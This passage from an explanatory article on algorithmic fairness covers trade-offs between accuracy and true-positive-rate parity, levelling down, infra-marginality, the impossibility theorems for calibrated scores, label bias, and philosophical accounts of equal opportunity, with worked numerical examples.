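Most methods have a setting, such as λ, that controls how strongly they enforce parity. Running a method at several settings and plotting accuracy against the gap gives a trade-off curve. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates. Of the six results in the table of tweet classifiers, only balanced reweighting and the loss term are on the front. Reweighting is 1.2 points more accurate than the loss term, but its gap is 3.9 points larger.

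To choose between such results, researchers may calculate the distance to an ideal point with an accuracy of 100% and no gap:

distance = √[(100 − accuracy)² + gap²]

The loss term does slightly better than reweighting, with a distance of 27.2 against 28.0. But the distance weights a point of accuracy and a point of the RMS gap equally, which is arbitrary. If accuracy had one and a half times as much weight, reweighting would do better. The distance can also make useless classifiers look better than they are. One that labeled every tweet happy would have an accuracy of 50% and no gap, so its distance would be 50, barely worse than the uncorrected classifier's 49.

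Another option is the area under the trade-off curve, which rewards a method for doing well over a range of settings. These three approaches can disagree, as in this invented example:

| RMS gap (points) | Accuracy, method 1 | Accuracy, method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 76% |
| 10 | 78% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 74% |

Method 1 comes closest to the ideal point, with a distance of 24.2 at a gap of 10, compared with 26.5 for method 2 at a gap of 5. Method 2 has the larger area because its average accuracy over the range is 75%, compared with 74% for method 1. But the area depends on the range, and method 1 would have the larger area over gaps from 10 to 15 alone. A hospital or bank that could accept a gap of no more than 5 points would be better served by method 2, which is 14 points more accurate at that gap.

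Reporting one row per method means choosing a point on each curve. Shen and colleagues looked for settings that reduced bias while keeping accuracy as close as possible to the method's best, and note that the field has no standard rule for this choice. In the example, method 1 would look better under their rule. Method 2 would look better over this range if the rule were to choose the smallest gap, but on real data that rule can select a nearly constant classifier, as it did when Han and colleagues tested INLP.

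The underlying model can also affect which method does best. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their method with DEMV, which resamples the training data. Their method did better with XGBoost, while DEMV did better with a random forest, although both models are built from decision trees. A developer can avoid some of these problems by setting the largest acceptable gap or the lowest acceptable accuracy in advance, then comparing methods on data not used to choose their settings.

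### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. In political philosophy, critics of strict equality call the second case levelling down and object that it can make some people worse off without making anyone better off. When the lender raises group A's threshold to 680, it refuses 20 more creditworthy people in group A and approves nobody new in group B, yet the TPR gap falls from 0.2 to 0.

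Some methods encourage a model to close the gap by doing worse on the better-served group. In Shen and colleagues' loss term, that group's weight becomes negative if λ is larger than the group's share of the training examples in a batch. Training then pushes up the loss on those examples until the groups' losses match.

Post-processing usually involves some levelling down as well. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost of serving each group is a convex function of its TPR, so it rises more and more steeply as the TPR moves away from the group's cheapest rate. The cheapest common TPR therefore lies between the rates the lender would choose for each group separately. Moving to it normally lowers the TPR of the best-served group and raises that of the worst-served group.

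Defenders of parity can reply that the criterion doesn't require levelling down. The lender could lower group B's threshold to 520 and leave group A's alone, or a regulator could require parity and also forbid lowering any group's TPR. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when the developer can no longer invest in better features and more data. This reply works if someone will pay for the improvement. In the example, lowering group B's threshold means 30 more loans to people who will default.

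A second reply applies when places are limited. With thresholds of 640 and 560, the lender approves 162 people, almost the same as the original 160. Ten creditworthy people in group A no longer get loans, but five in group B now do. This redistributes loans, and whether that is justified depends on the claims of the two groups. The reply does not apply to medical diagnosis, where detecting fewer heart attacks in men does not help women.

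The better-served group's advantage may also have come from a stereotype. In the tweet data, a model that associates African American English with happiness will recognise happy tweets in that dialect very well and sad ones badly. Removing the association may lower the TPR for happy tweets in that dialect, but it benefits people who write sad ones, and overall accuracy on the balanced test set rose.

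Finally, some egalitarians hold that unequal treatment is wrong in itself, so ending it has value even if nobody is better off. This view seems more plausible for a public body that owes citizens equal treatment than for a system that detects tumours.

The RMS gap doesn't show whether a correction levelled groups up or down, but the change in balanced TPR is partial evidence. In Boubekraoui and colleagues' law school results, balanced TPR rose from 65.2% to 67.5% as the gap narrowed, so levelling down can't fully explain the narrowing. On the crime data, it fell from 45.2% to 42.2%, which suggests that the correction narrowed the gap partly by reducing correct recognition. Determining how each group was affected requires its TPRs before and after the correction.

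## Why do accurate, calibrated scores still give unequal true positive rates?

A score is calibrated within groups if, among the members of each group who receive a score of s, a share s truly belong to the class. For example, 60% of the women with a score of 0.6 are qualified, and so are 60% of the men with that score. Applying a single threshold to a calibrated score often produces unequal true positive rates, even though the score means the same thing for everyone.

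Suppose an employer scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and shortlists everyone who scores above 0.5:

| Group | Score | Applicants | Qualified | Unqualified | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 50 | Yes |
| A | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 450 | No |
| B | 0.6 | 500 | 300 | 200 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 500 | 200 | 300 | No |

The scores are calibrated, half of each group is qualified, and the employer shortlists half of each group. Yet the TPR is 450/500 = 0.9 in group A and 300/500 = 0.6 in group B, and the FPRs are 0.1 and 0.4. The groups differ only in how well the employer's information separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

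### The infra-marginality objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a gap like this is poor evidence of discrimination. They say that on the usual legal and economic view, fairness depends on decisions at the margin, meaning whether everyone has to clear the same bar. The employer passes that test. Error rates also reflect people far from the bar, so they depend on how the scores are spread within each group, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

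A single threshold also has a practical justification. Suppose a judge is deciding whom to detain before trial, and society considers preventing one violent crime worth detaining up to four people. Detention is then worthwhile when the risk of such a crime exceeds 1/4. If this tradeoff is the same for everyone, so is the best threshold.

To equalise the TPRs, the employer would have to give up that threshold. It could lower group A's TPR to 0.6 by rejecting a third of the group A applicants with a 0.9 chance of being qualified, while still shortlisting people from group B with a 0.6 chance. Or it could raise group B's TPR to 0.9 by shortlisting three quarters of the group B applicants who scored 0.4, which would add 150 qualified people and 225 unqualified ones.

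Corbett-Davies and Goel's main example uses defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Release is the advantaged outcome here, so equality of opportunity means equal FPRs, where a false positive is the detention of someone who would not have reoffended. With a risk threshold of 25% for everyone, Black defendants have the higher FPR. The most efficient way to equalise the rates is to detain white defendants above a risk of 17% and Black defendants above 31%. The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but only this order fits the consequences it describes. A white defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can hurt both groups, because most victims of violent crime know the offender, so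 Black communities would suffer many of the extra crimes.

In a rewritten version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) use diabetes screening instead. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that if doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans.

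The gap in TPRs must be much smaller, though. The 19% of Asian Americans below the threshold each have a risk under 1.5%, so undetected cases make up at most 0.3% of the whole group. Since 11% of the group has diabetes, the TPR is at least 97%. The same calculation gives at least 95% for white Americans, so the TPRs differ by no more than about 5 percentage points. The example is a strong objection to equal FPRs but a weak one to equality of opportunity, which here concerns people who have diabetes.

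Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the best threshold policy violates both demographic parity and equal FPRs. Swapping the two labels turns an FPR into 1 − TPR, so the result also covers equal TPRs. A shared threshold would therefore give exact parity only by coincidence. But the theorem doesn't set a minimum size for the gap, and most people who care about parity would accept a gap of half a percentage point.

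The objection also assumes that the risk estimates are right. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor offence. If so, a model trained on arrests overstates the risk for Black defendants, and applying a single threshold to its scores holds them to a stricter standard than white defendants.

### Would better features close the gap?

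Hardt and colleagues argue that parity rewards better information, and their argument applies fully to the employer. If a new test split group B into applicants with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, both groups would have a TPR of 0.9 at the same threshold.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a higher error rate for a group doesn't always mean its scores are less informative. They compare how well the scores predict reoffending using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the Broward data, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. When they blurred the scores of Black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people, the false positive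 rates became equal only once the AUC had fallen to 0.57.

Error rates can differ between groups because the scores are less accurate for one group or because the base rates differ. The employer's scores have an AUC of 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B, and better features for group B would close the gap. In Broward County, the predictions were about equally good for both groups, and the false positive rates differed because the base rates did. A perfect predictor would close that gap too, since it makes no errors, but the gap may not shrink with each improvement in the features.

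Better information can create a gap in true positive rates (TPRs). Suppose the employer at first can only give scores of 0.6 and 0.4 in both groups, so both TPRs are 0.6. It then buys a test that works only for group A, which produces the scores in the table above. Everyone in group B is treated as before. Whether the employer is to blame for the gap seems to depend on whether it could have found a test that also worked for group B.

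*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) offers some support for seeking accuracy. It measures discrimination by the critics' single-threshold standard and proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers do better on that standard, including within each group. This result doesn't guarantee a smaller TPR gap.

Calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. The bank bases its scores only on neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. The bank can apply one threshold to everybody and still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-default areas. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice with a long history.

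The employer could likewise have produced group B's scores of 0.6 and 0.4 by ignoring information it had. The TPR gap can't show whether the employer was careless or group B was harder to assess, but it gives an auditor a reason to look for features the employer left out.

People's intuitions also seem to depend on the cause. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. When separate models for the two groups were equally accurate, or the survey gave no figures, participants preferred a combined system with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to keep the difference. The paper's abstract reports more support for keeping such differences when one group had less training data, but its introduction reports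 less. The researchers recruited through university and data-science networks, so other people might answer differently.

### Equal TPRs, equal precision and unequal base rates

The conflict is sharper when base rates differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains it with an identity involving the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, the share of positive predictions that are right.

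Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier produces N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing by N × (1 − p) gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose two other groups, C and D, have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and a PPV of 0.8 in both. The FPR is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group C and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group D. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

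| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 760 |

This classifier satisfies equality of opportunity and has equal PPVs, despite the unequal base rates. It can't also have equal FPRs, so equal PPVs conflict with the stricter criterion, equalized odds. The identity doesn't rule out equality of opportunity for every score that is equally reliable across groups, though people sometimes cite the impossibility results as if they did.

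Even the conflict between equalized odds and equal PPVs has an exception. If a classifier never accepts an unqualified person, its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group. It can then miss half the qualified people in each group and still satisfy both.

Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPVs and equal TPRs, the FPR for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants.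 The rest of the nearly twofold difference corresponds to a higher TPR for Black defendants.

When two groups share a threshold, the group with the higher base rate typically has both a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for two groups of 10,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%, and this pattern holds at every threshold.

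Chouldechova points out that equal PPVs and calibration are different conditions. The employer's scores are calibrated, but the PPV of its shortlist is 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B. A result about calibrated scores therefore needs a separate proof.

### The theorem for calibrated scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

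- **Calibration within groups**, as defined above.
- **Balance for the positive class**: people who truly belong to the class have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class**: so do people who don't belong to it.

They prove that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

The theorem assumes very little and holds for any scoring rule, including a random one. The model assumes that the rule's designer knows exactly what share of people with each combination of features belongs to the class. Real designers don't know this, so their problem is even harder. The model also assumes that a person's group adds no information once the features are known, which is no real restriction because the features may include the group.

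The proof takes only a few lines. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who truly belong to the class. If y is the average score of those people, x is the average score of everyone else and p is the base rate, then

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold in both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone in the class then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

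Calibration can coexist with balance for the positive class alone, because x can then differ between the groups. Chouldechova's identity leads to a similar conclusion, and the factor p/(1 − p) causes the conflict in both cases.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee that they hold. Both of the employer's groups have a base rate of 0.5, but qualified applicants score 0.82 on average in group A and 0.52 in group B. The employer could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.5, or by making group A's scores as uninformative as group B's.

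Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can be approximately met only with nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Their theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers if one treats the shares of true members among the accepted and among the rejected as two scores, so classifiers without false positives are no longer an exception. If such a classifier misses half the qualified people in each of groups C and D, a third of those it rejects in group C are qualified, compared with a ninth in group D. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes later work finding that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

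### A budget tied to accuracy

These theorems show that something must give, but not how much. In January 2026, Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for the total:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (share of group C among the qualified − share of group C among the unqualified)

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' average scores, computed separately for qualified and unqualified people. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between groups in how often people with the same score are qualified. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). The score must be calibrated for the population as a whole but need not be calibrated within each group. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

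They also give a version for any yes-or-no classifier. For groups C and D, the mean squared error is 0.118. Group C makes up 71% of the qualified people and 38% of the unqualified, a difference of 0.33, so the budget is 0.039. This is how the classifier spends it:

| Difference between groups C and D | Size | Contribution to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0 | 0 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| PPV | 0 | 0 |
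| Share of rejected people who are qualified | 0.15 | 0.023 |

If the TPR and PPV rose to 0.9 in both groups, the budget would fall to 0.021, and the two remaining differences would halve to 0.075. If the employer required equal FPRs instead, differences in the PPVs and in the shares in the last row would have to account for the whole budget. The budget would also grow if this change made the predictions less accurate.

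In experiments with the COMPAS data, adding features made the predictions more accurate and reduced total unfairness. Standard fairness methods from Fairlearn and AIF360 tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and total unfairness rose. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

That conclusion holds only for the net total. The identity adds signed differences, so a gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other. The employer's groups have equal base rates, which makes its budget zero, but their TPRs differ by 0.3 and an FPR gap of −0.3 cancels that difference. When the employer bought the test that worked only for group A, its mean squared error fell from 0.24 to 0.165 and the budget stayed at zero, but a TPR gap appeared. Elzayn and Goldin say that such offsets may not be ethically acceptable. An auditor who cares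 about the TPR gap still has to measure it directly.

They also show that the impossibility need not extend to outcomes with more than two values, and it need not hold for classifiers with three classes either. Suppose again that a classifier recognises every nurse and labels surgeons and physicians by coin toss, but that 60% of women are nurses, 20% surgeons and 20% physicians, while the shares for men are 20%, 40% and 40%. The confusion matrices still match, and now each label is also equally reliable for women and men, despite the unequal base rates and the many mistakes. Chouldechova's identity still applies to each class against the rest, so the one-versus-rest FPR for surgeons differs, at 0.125 for women and 0.33 for men.

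### One threshold in 117 chest X-ray models

A model may rank people less well in one group, as the employer's scores do in group B, or its scores may run higher in one group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for both patterns in 117 models that detect findings such as pneumonia in chest X-rays. There was one model for each combination of 13 findings and nine image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to give a TPR of 0.8 on a separate set of images.

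Two of the hospitals, both in the United States, had recorded patients' race. The differences below are between the highest and lowest racial group:

| | MIMIC-CXR hospital | CheXpert hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in TPR | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in FPR | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in FPR | 12 points | 6 points |
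| Models in which one group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest TPR | 60 | 48 |
| Number expected by chance | about 29 | 39 |

A low FPR often came with more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the median FPR was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients, while the median TPRs were 50% and 70%. Scores that run lower in one group would produce this pattern, because a shared threshold is then effectively stricter for that group. The evidence is weaker at the second hospital, where 48 is not far above 39. The models also share patients and encoders, so they are not 117 independent tests.

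An auditor who tested only TPRs would have found no significant racial gap at either hospital, but that doesn't show the rates were equal. Most findings appear in a minority of X-rays, so the TPRs are estimated from fewer images than the FPRs and are noisier. The AUC tests could also have missed real differences. At the first hospital, the median difference in AUC was 0.060, and a difference typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant.

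Different training did not remove the FPR differences. Lotfinia and colleagues tested another 299 models, some with encoders trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category and some with an untrained encoder that had random weights. The median difference within hospitals was between 9 and 10 points for both kinds. They suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test separate thresholds.

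Whether separate thresholds would be an improvement depends on what the scores mean. If a given score corresponds to the same risk of disease in every group, a shared threshold treats patients with the same estimated risk alike, and Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection applies in full. If the same score corresponds to a higher risk in Hispanic patients than in white patients, the shared threshold holds Hispanic patients to a stricter standard, and a lower threshold for them would correct this. Telling these two situations apart requires checking calibration within each group, because AUCs, TPRs and FPRs can't distinguish them.

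## Do equal true positive rates amount to equal opportunity?

To calculate a true positive rate, an auditor needs to know who truly belongs to the class, but in practice relies on a recorded label, such as a repaid loan, a manager's good rating or an arrest. If the record is less accurate for one group, equal rates can hide unequal treatment. Even when the record is accurate, people may not have had an equal chance to earn the label.

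### When the label is wrong

Suppose a company tests hiring software on 200 men and 200 women it already employs. The software uses only their original applications, and the label is the rating their managers later gave them. Half of each sex are good at the job, but managers give good ratings to fewer of the capable women than of the capable men. Only capable employees get good ratings, and the software selects only capable employees.

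| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good at the job | 100 | 100 |
| Good at the job and rated good | 90 | 60 |
| Rated good and selected | 72 | 48 |
| Good at the job, rated poor, but selected | 2 | 8 |
| TPR based on ratings | 72/90 = 0.80 | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| TPR based on ability | 74/100 = 0.74 | 56/100 = 0.56 |

The software satisfies equality of opportunity according to the ratings, but a capable man is much more likely to be selected than a capable woman. If r is the share of capable people with a correct label, t the selection rate among them, and f the selection rate among capable people with a wrong label, then

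TPR based on ability = r × t + (1 − r) × f

Here t is 0.8 and f is 0.2 for both sexes, so the hidden gap is (0.9 − 0.6) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18. If the software predicted the ratings perfectly, t would be 1 and f would be 0, so the measured TPRs would both be 1, but the hidden gap would grow to 0.3. Hardt and colleagues' argument that parity rewards better prediction therefore depends on an unbiased label.

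A label can also be accurate but record something other than what the decision-maker wants to predict. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, for example, but risk tools often predict who will be arrested. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, cites a 1976 US Supreme Court case about a law that set a higher drinking age for young men. The Court doubted arrest figures for drunk driving because police might arrest reckless young men but escort young women home. Hellman also notes a proposal to base crime predictions only on arrests for serious violence, which are probably more reliable.

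The choice of label also reflects someone's interests. Repayment shows whether a loan made money for the lender, not whether it helped the borrower. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness build in decision-makers' interests, such as profit. He wants researchers to instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare.

### When the label is missing

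A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. It therefore can't detect a gap in true positive rates between groups from its own records. Everyone known to have repaid was approved, so the measured true positive rate is 1 in every group, however many creditworthy people the lender refused.

Testing a new classifier on past borrowers can also be misleading. The lender in the loan example approved 80 of the 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 30 of the 50 in group B. Suppose a new classifier approves 90% of these known repayers in each group (72 in A and 27 in B), plus 4 of the 20 creditworthy applicants in each group whom the lender refused. Its TPR measured on past borrowers is 0.9 in both groups, but its true TPR is 76/100 = 0.76 in group A and 31/50 = 0.62 in group B.

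The lender could learn more by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of those loans would go bad. It could also use outcomes from elsewhere. The credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues counts default on any account, so it can include people a particular lender turned away, though not people who have never had credit.

### The same numbers from different causes

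Even with a reliable label, the cause of a gap in true positive rates remains unknown. For example, Hardt and colleagues invent two populations with identical statistics, but the most accurate score is a form of profiling in one and a person's wealth in the other.

In both populations, 88% of the favoured group and 12% of the other group would repay. If the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, the TPRs are 98% and 50%.

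The same correction also has opposite meanings. The lender satisfies equalized odds by subtracting 1 from every score in the favoured group and adding 1 to every score in the other.

- In the profiling population, the original score was a person's financial record plus or minus 1 for their group. The correction removes the group adjustment.
- In the wealth population, the original score ignored group, so the correction introduces a group adjustment. Two people with a wealth score of 0.5 each have a 73% chance of repaying, but their corrected scores are −0.5 and 1.5.

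Hardt and colleagues describe the adjustment in the wealth population as a sort of affirmative action and defend it because it shifts the burden of uncertainty to the decision-maker. Someone who thinks people with equal risk should be treated equally would reject it.

Measuring more features may not show which explanation is correct. An analyst who knew everyone's group, financial record and wealth could find that wealth always equals the financial record plus or minus 1, which fits both explanations. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness.

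### What theories of equal opportunity require

Philosophers disagree about what equal opportunity means. Suppose two groups each contain 100 equally talented and hard-working children. Good schools help 80 children in group A qualify for a profession, while poor schools help only 40 in group B. An employer then hires three quarters of the qualified people in each group, 60 from group A and 30 from group B.

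Under the ideal of **careers open to talents**, employers must judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. This employer may well do so, and its TPR is 0.75 in both groups.

John Rawls's **fair equality of opportunity** is stricter and requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Here such people have a 60% or 30% chance of getting the job depending on their background, so the society fails the test even though the employer's TPRs are equal.

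The economist John Roemer separates effort, which people are responsible for, from circumstances, which they are not. Since circumstances also affect how much effort people make, he measures effort by a person's rank among people in the same circumstances. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where effort is years of education and the circumstance is gender. Of the women, Alice has five years and Anna three, and of the men, Ben has seven and Bob five. Rawls's principle would give Alice and Bob equal prospects because they have the same years of education, while Roemer's would give Alice and Ben equal prospects because each ranks first among applicants of their gender.

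If people at every rank have the same chance of being hired in each group, the groups' overall hiring rates must also be equal. Roemer's rule, applied directly to hiring, therefore leads to demographic parity, not equal TPRs.

Heidari and colleagues also express fairness criteria in terms of these theories. They define a person's advantage as the benefit received minus the benefit deserved. Under their version of Rawls's principle, equally deserving people must have the same chance of each level of advantage, whatever their circumstances.

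Suppose the deserved benefit is the true label, 1 or 0, and the benefit received is the prediction. Someone who would repay has an advantage of 0 if approved and −1 if refused, so the principle requires equal TPRs. Someone who would default has an advantage of 1 if approved and 0 if refused, so it also requires equal FPRs. Together, these conditions are equalized odds. Other assumptions lead to other criteria:

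| Criterion | Benefit people deserve | Benefit they receive | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | True label | Prediction | Rawls |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | Prediction | Rawls |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | Squared prediction error | Rawls |
| Equal predictive values | Prediction | True label | Roemer |

Heidari and colleagues emphasise that equalized odds assumes everyone with the same true label is equally deserving. They warn that labels at best reflect current conditions, which past injustice may have shaped. Their version of Rawls's principle also requires that circumstances not affect what people deserve. In the school example, circumstances clearly affect who qualifies, so equal TPRs satisfy the formula without achieving Rawls's aim. Equal TPRs are closer to the principle of careers open to talents, with an added check on results.

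The link between predictive values and Roemer's theory is weaker. It depends on treating a positive prediction as the same rank in every group, even if 30% of one group and 50% of another receive one. But the underlying moral idea is familiar from drink-driving laws, which punish drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they cause an accident.

Heidari and colleagues interpret the impossibility results as a conflict between moral assumptions. They argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so a classifier often need not satisfy both criteria.

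They also tested what happens when the criterion doesn't fit the setting. They trained models to predict crime rates using data on 1,994 US communities. Forcing the prediction errors to be similar for majority-white and other communities left the disadvantaged group much worse off than maximising its average benefit directly. They made up the formulas for benefit, so the experiment shows only that the wrong criterion can do harm.

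Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose a more general principle, that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects. Equal true positive rates follow if the true label is such a feature. This condition is plausible when the label is repayment and the outcome is a loan, but it is harder to apply to occupation labels, where no class is the advantaged one.

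### Can unequal rates be fair?

Equal TPRs can thus fall short of equal opportunity. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that they aren't necessary for fair prediction either. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random and then go to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if the labeled chance is above 0.5.

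| Room | Chance of heads | People | Heads | Tails | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 3 | Heads |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 7 | Tails |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 4 | Heads |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Tails |

Half the coins in each room land heads, but the TPR is 0.9 in room A and 0.6 in room B. The employer with calibrated scores also had unequal TPRs, but one could suspect that employer of ignoring useful information. The coin algorithm uses all the information there is and takes no account of rooms. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, so equal TPRs can't be necessary for fairness. Of the 11 statistical criteria he considers, the example rules out all but calibration within groups.

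Hedden accepts, however, that rooms are unlike race or gender, which affect people's lives and have been grounds for oppression. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. Random assignment would give two very large rooms almost the same mix of coins, so a large gap in error rates would be unlikely. A persistent gap between large groups of women and men therefore needs an explanation.

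Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example involves an unusual kind of probability. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often he reoffends, so it has to rely on data about other people. Viganò and colleagues argue that this reliance conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual, so such predictions may have to meet extra conditions, such as equalized odds, to be fair.

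So the coin example doesn't settle the matter for ordinary predictions about people. But in Hedden's second version, a calibrated algorithm predicts real behaviour, such as loan default, and people again go to rooms at random. Such an algorithm could learn from other people's data without treating anyone unfairly because of their room. The dispute then depends on whether race and gender differ from rooms in a way that requires equal error rates, and the distinction between kinds of probability doesn't answer that on its own.

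Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and he sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

Hedden's argument also concerns predictions, whereas a TPR depends on the threshold a decision-maker chooses. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* treats biased predictions and unjust allocations as separate problems with separate solutions. Hedden suggests that the best response to an unfair outcome may be to leave the algorithm alone and use different thresholds for different groups. Hardt and colleagues equalise TPRs this way, so one can accept the coin argument and still favour parity in some decisions. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues instead that standards of justice apply to predictive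 models themselves, not only to the decisions made with them.

### Why error rates still matter

Hellman offers the strongest case for comparing error rates, although she doesn't claim that a gap proves unfairness. She argues that predictive value bears on what we should believe, while fairness usually concerns what we do. What we should do depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a doctor may think a baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies and still recommend treatment, because missing a case would be fatal.

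One of her examples is an exam that gives prepared and unprepared students an A or a C:

| | Prepared, A | Prepared, C | Unprepared, A | Unprepared, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Men | 16 | 22 | 5 | 57 |

An A has almost the same predictive value for both sexes, since 75% of the women and 76% of the men who get one are prepared. But prepared men are still at a disadvantage, because only 42% of them get an A, compared with 91% of prepared women.

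Hellman prefers to compare groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If this ratio differs between groups, the decision-maker may be weighing the two kinds of mistake differently for each. Groups can have equal ratios but different TPRs. For example, if both error rates are 10% in one group and 30% in another, the ratio is 1 in both groups, but the TPRs are 0.9 and 0.7.

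She concedes that the ratio can mislead, because it also depends on how many people in each group are easy to classify. In Hedden's rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1, although everyone faces the same rule. Her claim is that unequal ratios give us two reasons for caution when the worse-off group has suffered past mistreatment:

- The data may be biased, so it is worth spending more to check and improve them.
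- The data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, which the decision would compound. If victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them makes them suffer for it again.

Hellman also rejects the defence that unequal error rates benefit other members of the group, as in Corbett-Davies and Goel's point about crime in Black communities. She accepts that such effects matter morally, but says they can't make up for unfairness to the people being scored. If an exam unfairly gave prepared men low grades, the reduced competition for jobs that unprepared men then faced would not justify those grades.

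Her argument also explains why anyone investigating a TPR gap should examine the history behind the label as well as the classifier.

### What US law compares

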